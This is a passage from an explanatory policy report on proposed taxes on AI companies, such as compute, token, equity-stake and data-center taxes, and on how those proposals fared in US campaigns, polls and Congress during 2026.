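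Senator Mark Kelly hasn't settled on a tax. His plan's other options are charges for large-scale use of power, water and land, and taxes on profits from AI advertising tools, according to his office. A charge on power would bring in steady revenue from the start, even from unprofitable companies, while a windfall tax might raise nothing for years and then a great deal. Kelly would keep the fund outside Congress's normal spending process, which would protect retraining money from annual budget fights but couldn't guarantee that it arrived when workers needed it.

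### Paying tax in shares

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own stock. They argue that the public supplied the writing, images and conversations that trained these systems, often without consent, and should own part of the result. They cite a court settlement that gave a 23 percent stake in Clearview AI to people whose facial images the company had collected.

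To give the public 10 percent of a company with 90 million shares, the company would issue 10 million new ones. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but someone who had owned 10 percent of the company would own 9 percent. The company would pay no cash, so the government could collect the tax from OpenAI or Anthropic before either made a profit. This is an advantage over a profits tax, and over a compute tax that a young company might have to borrow to pay.

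Deciding what kind of shares to issue is harder. If companies issued the kinds they already have, the public would get part of every business they run, so a stake in Amazon would include its warehouses. A company could instead move its AI into a subsidiary and issue shares in that. But it might then shift profits out of the subsidiary, which would have no other outside shareholders watching it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also consider a new kind of share with guaranteed board seats, votes or rights to profits.

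A tax paid in company stock would probably face a court challenge. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oystermen paid in shells, but no court has decided whether company stock is close enough to cash to be collected this way. If it isn't, the government might have to pay for the shares.

Bernie Sanders adopted the idea in June 2026 in the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) calls it the first AI tax in history. Sanders wants half the equity of the largest companies, although the professors' original article rejected a controlling stake. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI-related business, according to NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society. Seven commissioners would run the fund and pay out 5 percent of its value each year (Avi-Yonah,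 2026, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*).

Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion and pay every American around $1,000 in the first year. No compute tax at an ordinary rate would raise nearly as much. But if $7 trillion is half the companies' value, together they are worth $14 trillion, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that OpenAI and Anthropic planned to go public at about $1 trillion each. Most of the fund would therefore consist of shares in older technology companies. The estimate also depends on share prices not falling because of the tax.

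Finding the cash would be another problem. The fund would need $350 billion a year, which is 5 percent of its $7 trillion. If the companies paid dividends of 1 percent, the fund would receive $70 billion and would have to sell shares or borrow to cover the other $280 billion. Selling shares would gradually reduce the public's voting power. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would rather borrow against the shares, but a fund that did so every year would be in trouble if AI stocks crashed.

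A one-time tax can't discourage investments that companies have already made, but it can discourage new ones if it also applies to companies that grow large later, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz want. Under Sanders's threshold, the owners of a startup with $199 million in sales could lose half of it by selling slightly more. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would slow AI somewhat, by making investment less attractive and by letting public representatives delay harmful products.

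Those representatives would also have a conflict of interest. Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2026) say in *Let the Public Share in the Rewards of Artificial Intelligence* that public ownership would let directors weigh the public interest. But Coy, in *Everyone Wants to Tax A.I. The Big Disagreement*, notes that they also promise investors a Treasury that cares about the share price, and asks how the fund would vote when the two conflict. A safety delay that cut the fund's value by 10 percent would cost each American about $100 in dividends. Coy thinks regulation is more likely to prevent disasters. OpenAI itself suggested in April that the public hold stakes in companies that use AI as well as those that build it, which would at least spread the risk.

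### Taxes for any future, and the cost of waiting

Muresianu argues that nobody knows how disruptive AI will be, so Congress should choose reforms that make sense whatever happens. A VAT and a corporate tax with full deductions would collect more if AI made people richer, and would do little damage if AI fell short of expectations. Bunn and Muresianu write that the country once relied on tariffs and on taxes on particular goods because officials could collect them at ports and distilleries. Technology later made it practical to tax income and consumption broadly, and they think a token tax would reverse that progress.

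Muresianu would also raise the limit on deductions for worker training and change unemployment insurance, for which employers pay more if they have laid off many people. Muresianu says these higher charges make companies reluctant to hire. But they also make layoffs more expensive, so ending them could encourage some employers to replace staff with AI. Ramzanali's list includes the opposite policy, a layoff tax.

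Wamhoff and colleagues reply that Congress has waited too long before. During the Industrial Revolution, the country had no lasting income or corporate tax to share the gains, and many displaced workers didn't live to benefit from those gains. Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI* likewise argues that governments should prepare options now instead of improvising later.

This is a good argument for having a tax ready, but a weaker one for a compute tax. Payroll taxes raise about $1.8 trillion a year, so a sudden 10 percent fall in taxable wages would cost the government $180 billion, before counting lost income tax. A 3 percent tax on $200 billion of AI revenue would replace $6 billion of that. A VAT of about 1.8 percent could replace all of it, but the government would probably need a couple of years to set one up. Congress could borrow in the meantime, as it did during the pandemic, though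 federal debt already exceeds annual GDP. A broad tax that starts at a low rate before wages fall rapidly would therefore be the best protection. Muresianu already supports a VAT, so the two sides disagree more about whether AI needs its own tax than about whether to act now.

The table compares the main options by the three aims.

| Instrument | Raising revenue | Slowing automation | Giving the public a visible share |
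|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Little at low rates | Briefly, where AI is barely cheaper than a worker | Small payments, if Congress pays out the money |
| Broad consumption tax | Most, and fairly steady | Hardly at all | Only if Congress pays out the money |
| Higher taxes on profits and capital gains | Potentially large, but late and uneven | Slightly, if equipment deductions shrink | Clear if paired with a tax cut, as in Khosla's plan |
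| Windfall profits tax | Uncertain, perhaps years away | Hardly at all | Only if Congress pays out the money |
| Public stake in AI companies | Large if share prices hold | Somewhat, through lower investment and public votes | Strong, through ownership and dividends |

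## Compute taxation in Congress and the 2026 elections

Democrats began campaigning on AI job losses in the spring of 2026, and several proposed new taxes to pay for their remedies. On April 21 the Working Families Party, a small progressive party that often backs Democrats, presented a jobs plan with the support of more than two dozen Democratic candidates and representatives, according to Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026). Five weeks later, Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on the energy data centers use.

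Warren warned that without higher taxes on AI fortunes the country faced mass layoffs, a financial crash and a "permanent underclass", according to Broadband Breakfast. Most of the revenue from her program would probably have come from taxes other than a compute tax. In March she had reintroduced a bill to impose a 2 percent annual tax on the roughly 260,000 Americans worth more than $50 million. A legislator could therefore agree with most of her program without favoring a tax on computing.

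### Tom Steyer's token tax in California

Tom Steyer, the billionaire climate activist, made a token tax part of his campaign for governor of California. In *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan*, his campaign promised to ask voters to approve the tax. The revenue would go to a state wealth fund that would invest in infrastructure, clean energy, housing, schools and health care. Steyer also promised good jobs and benefits to workers affected by AI, and said California would be the first major economy to guarantee them.

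Steyer put more than $215 million of his own money into the primary for California governor, making it the most expensive primary campaign in the country, according to Fortune (2026). California sends the top two candidates to the general election regardless of party. Steyer finished third on June 2, behind the Democrat Xavier Becerra and the Republican Steve Hilton, according to *Steyer's exit from California governor's race could spell bad news* (Nieves, 2026).

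The result is weak evidence of how voters viewed the token tax, which probably gained or lost Steyer few votes because voters had many other reasons to support or oppose him. Some of his voters told reporters that they chose him for his work on climate change and despite his wealth, while rivals accused him of trying to buy the election.

### Trump's "giving back" and Altman's public fund

On the day Steyer lost, Bernie Sanders announced his bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund. Three days later, a reporter on Air Force One asked President Trump whether the government might take stakes in AI companies. Trump brought up Intel, the chipmaker that had given the government 10 percent of its shares in return for federal help. He said the deal had made the country about $50 billion, according to a transcript published by Senate Democrats (2026). Axios' *Trump*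 (2026) quotes him saying that a partnership between AI companies and the public "would be a beautiful thing".

On June 10 Trump told reporters that he would soon meet 12 or 15 top executives and that they were "talking about giving back something to the public", which he said would become "very rich". Reuters' *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026) says he was apparently referring to a government stake. He did not endorse a compute tax or any other tax. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes the stakes he was discussing as voluntary, whereas Sanders would force companies to hand over shares.

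Trump's talk of government equity surprised some of the leading AI companies, four people familiar with the matter told the Washington Examiner (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026). On July 6, Trump again hinted at a public "contribution" from AI firms but offered few details (Chow, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*, 2026).

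Axios gives the example of a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion. If the government sold the shares, it would raise about $220 for each American adult. If it kept them and the company paid a 1 percent dividend, each adult would get about $2 a year. Making the public "very rich" would take much larger stakes, or share prices far above today's.

Sam Altman of OpenAI promoted public stakes before Trump or Sanders spoke about them. Axios reported that he had pressed the idea on the administration over the previous year. OpenAI published a proposal for a public wealth fund in April, and Altman later discussed the subject with Sanders, according to Fortune (2026).

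Altman's reported change of mind about a compute tax is not clear-cut. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares, alongside a tax on land, with the proceeds going to every adult citizen. It did not propose a tax on computing, and he still prefers shares. The industry's offer may have shrunk since then. Axios reports that its advocates talk about stakes of 1 to 5 percent, while the 2021 plan would have given the public about 5 percent within two years and more each year after that.

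In late May, Altman told a conference that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, according to Roll Call. If he is right, there is less need for a tax to help displaced workers, although the case for sharing AI's profits doesn't depend on job losses.

Public stakes also suit AI companies better than a token tax does. A government that owns shares gains when the companies grow, and Axios notes that this fits Trump's light regulation of the industry. A token tax would immediately raise the companies' prices or cut their margins. Among the other companies, Anthropic has been the most open to a tax, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, has suggested one of 3 percent of revenue. Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposes taxing tokens.

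### The $27 million primary in Manhattan

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, ran in the June 23 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. He wanted to pay an AI dividend, which Gizmodo describes as direct payments to people whose jobs AI replaces. His plan included a tax on companies' use of AI, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*.

Bores was better known for the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires the largest AI companies to write, publish and follow safety procedures. The law made him the main target of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates). Newsday (2026) reported before the vote that the group, whose main funders include investors in OpenAI, had spent more than $7 million on ads against him.

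Pro-Bores groups linked to Anthropic spent $19.26 million, while Leading the Future, on the other side, spent $8.15 million, according to election filings cited in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by 39 to 35 percent with most of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

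Neither side gained much from its spending. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that the pro-regulation side had wanted to boast of electing a champion and couldn't. Fortune counted 35 elections in which AI companies had spent millions and gained very little. By late June, Leading the Future alone had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

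The fight in Manhattan was about safety rules, so it doesn't show how hard the industry would resist a tax. But a 3 percent tax on $200 billion of AI revenue would cost the companies $6 billion a year, and $100 million would cover about six days of that. If AI companies thought Congress might pass such a tax, they could afford a far larger campaign than the one they ran in 2026.

### Michigan, from a token tax to public ownership

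Mallory McMorrow gave more detail than Steyer or Bores. Her plan for the US Senate race in Michigan included two charges on business, according to Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?*. "Companies that automate away jobs" would pay into an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund for training and apprenticeships. All companies using AI would pay a token tax to support public programs such as Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes, and SNAP, which helps them buy food.

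NOTUS reported that the apprenticeships were for people early in their careers and that the plan would also have expanded unemployment benefits. The focus on early-career workers was sensible, since the best evidence of harm from AI concerns young office workers. But the first charge would have required officials to prove which companies had automated jobs away, a problem robot taxes have faced since 2017.

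McMorrow suspended her campaign in July (The New Republic, *Who Benefits From Mallory McMorrow’s Exit in the Michigan Senate Race?*). Her name stayed on the August 4 ballot, and she received 4 percent of the vote. Abdul El-Sayed beat Representative Haley Stevens by fewer than 15,000 votes (Rodriguez, 2026, *El-Sayed Wins Michigan Senate Primary*).

Michigan's Democratic primary offered a choice between different ways of making AI companies contribute, so its result was not a rejection of the idea that they should pay more. El-Sayed called for public ownership of AI, and Stevens told Bridge Michigan that the companies should do their part to support the tax base. In November El-Sayed defeated the Republican Mike Rogers (Associated Press, *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race*, 2026). He will enter the Senate in January with a more radical position on AI than McMorrow's.

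### What the polls asked

Steyer, Bores and McMorrow all lost, but polls published during the campaign found majority support for similar taxes. In June, Working Families Power, an advocacy group that works with the Working Families Party, released a survey of 2,511 working-class registered voters. According to Ramzanali, 69 percent favored taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for workers.

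The New Republic reported that the pollsters defined "working class" by family income, education, type of work, home ownership and whether people had savings to fall back on. They also interviewed extra people in swing districts. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more because of the extra interviews. Sampling error that small can't explain a result of 69 percent, but the result applies only to working-class voters, not to the whole electorate.

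Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* noted that the tax was the least popular idea in the survey. A later Common Dreams article put support for retraining and apprenticeships at 85 percent. At least 16 percent of these voters therefore supported the training but not the tax, even though they were told that large corporations would pay it.

The wording also helped the tax by naming an unpopular payer and a sympathetic purpose without mentioning higher prices for AI services or slower growth. It described a tax on employers who replace workers, which is closer to a robot tax or a layoff tax than to a compute tax.

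According to Ramzanali's summary, Project 270's October poll of registered voters in presidential battleground states found that 64 percent supported new taxes on "AI and big tech companies". The pollsters included Impact Research, a firm that usually works for Democrats. The quoted phrase combines two targets, so someone who is angry at social media companies but has no opinion about AI could easily say yes. It also doesn't specify a tax, so a respondent might have been thinking of higher corporate taxes, which Alphabet would pay and an unprofitable OpenAI would not.

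Another poll asked people to choose between two statements. Gizmodo reports that 55 percent agreed that tech companies should not make "unlimited profits from AI" and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates. A little over half as many chose the statement that companies should profit as much as the free market allows. Support was lower than in the other two polls, probably in part because respondents saw an argument for the other side. Both statements were about profits and jobs, and neither mentioned how a tax might affect prices.

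Sponsors can influence results like these without falsifying anything. A group that campaigns on AI job losses can choose which questions to ask, put worrying questions before the one about the tax, and publish only the surveys that help its cause. A technology trade group could ask whether Congress should tax AI if this raised prices and helped China, and would probably find much less support. The polls show that taxing AI companies was an easy position for a candidate to defend in 2026, but they are weak evidence that a particular token or data center tax would stay popular once voters had heard the case against it.

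Ravi Mangla, a spokesperson for Working Families Power, thought candidates were passing up "a political layup". He may have underestimated how many other things voters cared about, since people can support a tax in a survey without basing their vote on it.

### Josh Hawley, Mike Rounds and a divided Democratic Party

Republican senators were more cautious. Asked in June about the push to tax AI companies, Josh Hawley of Missouri told Roll Call that it was "not bad", then quickly moved on to guardrails, protection from higher electricity rates, and a say for working people in whether data centers come to their towns. He was open to the idea but did not commit to voting for a token tax.

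Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, gave the more common Republican answer. If the country taxes AI, he said, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". He wanted decisions about the technology made in the United States "rather than in China". Data centers would be more likely to move to Canada or the Gulf than to China. His concern about the pace of American development carries more weight if the tax is high enough to slow it.

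In August, House Democrats turned their proposals into legislation with Rep. Greg Casar's bill to tax AI and spend the money on jobs. His office argued that the bill would also save jobs by helping to cancel the tax advantage companies get when they automate. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, warned that if Congress did nothing, AI could bring "the biggest wealth transfer in history from the bottom to the top", according to Fortune (2026). Casar told DealBook, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that the tax would apply to "something that would grow as unemployment grows". But AI use can also grow while unemployment stays low, as it did in 2026.

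As chair of the Progressive Caucus, Casar was promoting many AI proposals, from the compute tax to a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Semafor reported that he was focusing on data privacy and limits on AI surveillance, where he saw a chance to work with conservative Republicans.

Democrats also disagreed about whether they wanted the data centers at all. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had proposed halting construction until national safeguards were in place. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* presented Ron Wyden's data center tax as an option for Democrats who wanted an alternative to a halt. The two plans partly conflict, because a long halt would keep Wyden's tax base from growing.

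Leddy reports in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* that Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC found Republicans in Congress largely quiet about a new AI tax. Some took positions on narrower questions. Bernie Moreno of Ohio, for example, wanted to tax away the incentives that states give to data centers.

### The November 3 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their best result since 1992, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). They also flipped seven Senate seats to reach at least 54, as Mesa reported the morning after the election in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026).

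Voters also decided ballot measures on data centers. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, counts 41 measures in ten states, while Weidinger (2026), in *Will New Taxes on Data Centers Pay for Expanded Benefits?*, counts 47. Both found that voters favored restrictions in every case but one, which Weidinger identifies as the small town of Harwood, North Dakota.

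Most of these measures restricted data center construction rather than taxing it. Voters who want to keep data centers out may not want the industry's money either. A county that bans data centers cannot collect the kind of revenue that Loudoun County uses to lower its residents' taxes.

Edwards also cites a Newsweek analysis in which the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center construction were the most likely to lose their seats. Party may partly explain this, because Republicans lost seats across the country. If most of the strong supporters were Republicans, many would have lost regardless of their views on data centers. The analysis would be more persuasive if it compared Republicans from similar districts who took different positions.

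Experts Edwards interviewed expected the new majorities to concentrate on electricity costs, environmental rules and public disclosure. Lauren Bridges of the University of Virginia listed direct taxes and fewer tax breaks among the ways to protect electricity customers. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected more federal mandates. Senate Democrats had already blocked a Republican-backed electricity bill that their leader, Chuck Schumer, called "toothless". They supported a stronger bill that would make data centers of at least 150 megawatts pay their grid costs. Such a charge would directly cover the harm to other customers, so passing it could weaken one of the arguments for a compute tax.

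### What had become law, and the votes a tax would need

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a tax on tokens, AI chips or data centers. The most important new state law was Virginia's tax on data center electricity, in force since July. Some Virginia counties had also raised their property tax on computers. The Senate's bill of November 19 would make data centers pay for energy and grid upgrades, but it was not a tax and still needed to pass the House.

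Casar's bill was at the committee stage, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10044 (119th) Policy Lenses*, and Wyden's tax was only a draft. Until January 3, Republicans control which bills get a vote, so neither is likely to pass before then, but their sponsors can introduce them in the new Congress.

The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, so the Ways and Means Committee acts before the Senate Finance Committee. Wyden is in line to chair the Finance Committee, which gives the data center tax a much better chance of a hearing and a committee vote than it had in 2026.

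A bill needs 218 votes in a full House, so Democrats could pass one without Republicans even if 40 of their own members voted no. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least six Republicans if they have 54 seats. They could avoid the 60-vote requirement through budget reconciliation, the procedure that Republicans used for the 2025 tax law. Reconciliation requires a simple majority, and because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie, Democrats would need 51 votes and could lose no more than three senators.

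Three is a small number for a party this varied. Mesa notes that the incoming Democrats include moderates such as James Talarico of Texas and Roy Cooper of North Carolina, both from states Trump carried. Reconciliation also excludes provisions with little connection to the budget. A tax would qualify easily, but Casar's rules on working hours and family leave in the new public jobs might not.

The president can veto a reconciliation bill like any other. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted in favor, supporters would need about 32 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators. Hawley's "not bad" is the most favorable comment Roll Call got from a Republican, so that much Republican support seems out of reach for now.

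A federal compute tax before January 2029 probably depends on Trump. He prefers voluntary stakes, and the one AI tax he has threatened would punish companies for building data centers abroad. He could perhaps negotiate stakes without new legislation, but Congress would have to approve paying dividends from them to the public. A narrower measure, such as ending bonus depreciation for data centers, might be easier to agree on because it would raise money for a larger budget bill without creating a new tax.

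Andrew Lautz of the Bipartisan Policy Center named two developments that could change the politics: a nationwide struggle among young people to find entry-level jobs, clearly connected to AI, and strong profits at AI companies. Neither had clearly happened by December. Brynjolfsson's payroll data point toward the first, but national unemployment was 4 percent, and the leading model companies had lost money for most of the year.

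States can tax electricity, equipment or sales of AI services without the president's approval, unless Congress stops them. In March the White House proposed a national AI framework that would override many state laws, and its effect on state taxes would depend on the final wording. Virginia's legislature will be the first to face the question of whether to tax, because the state's electricity tax ends in June 2028 unless lawmakers renew it.
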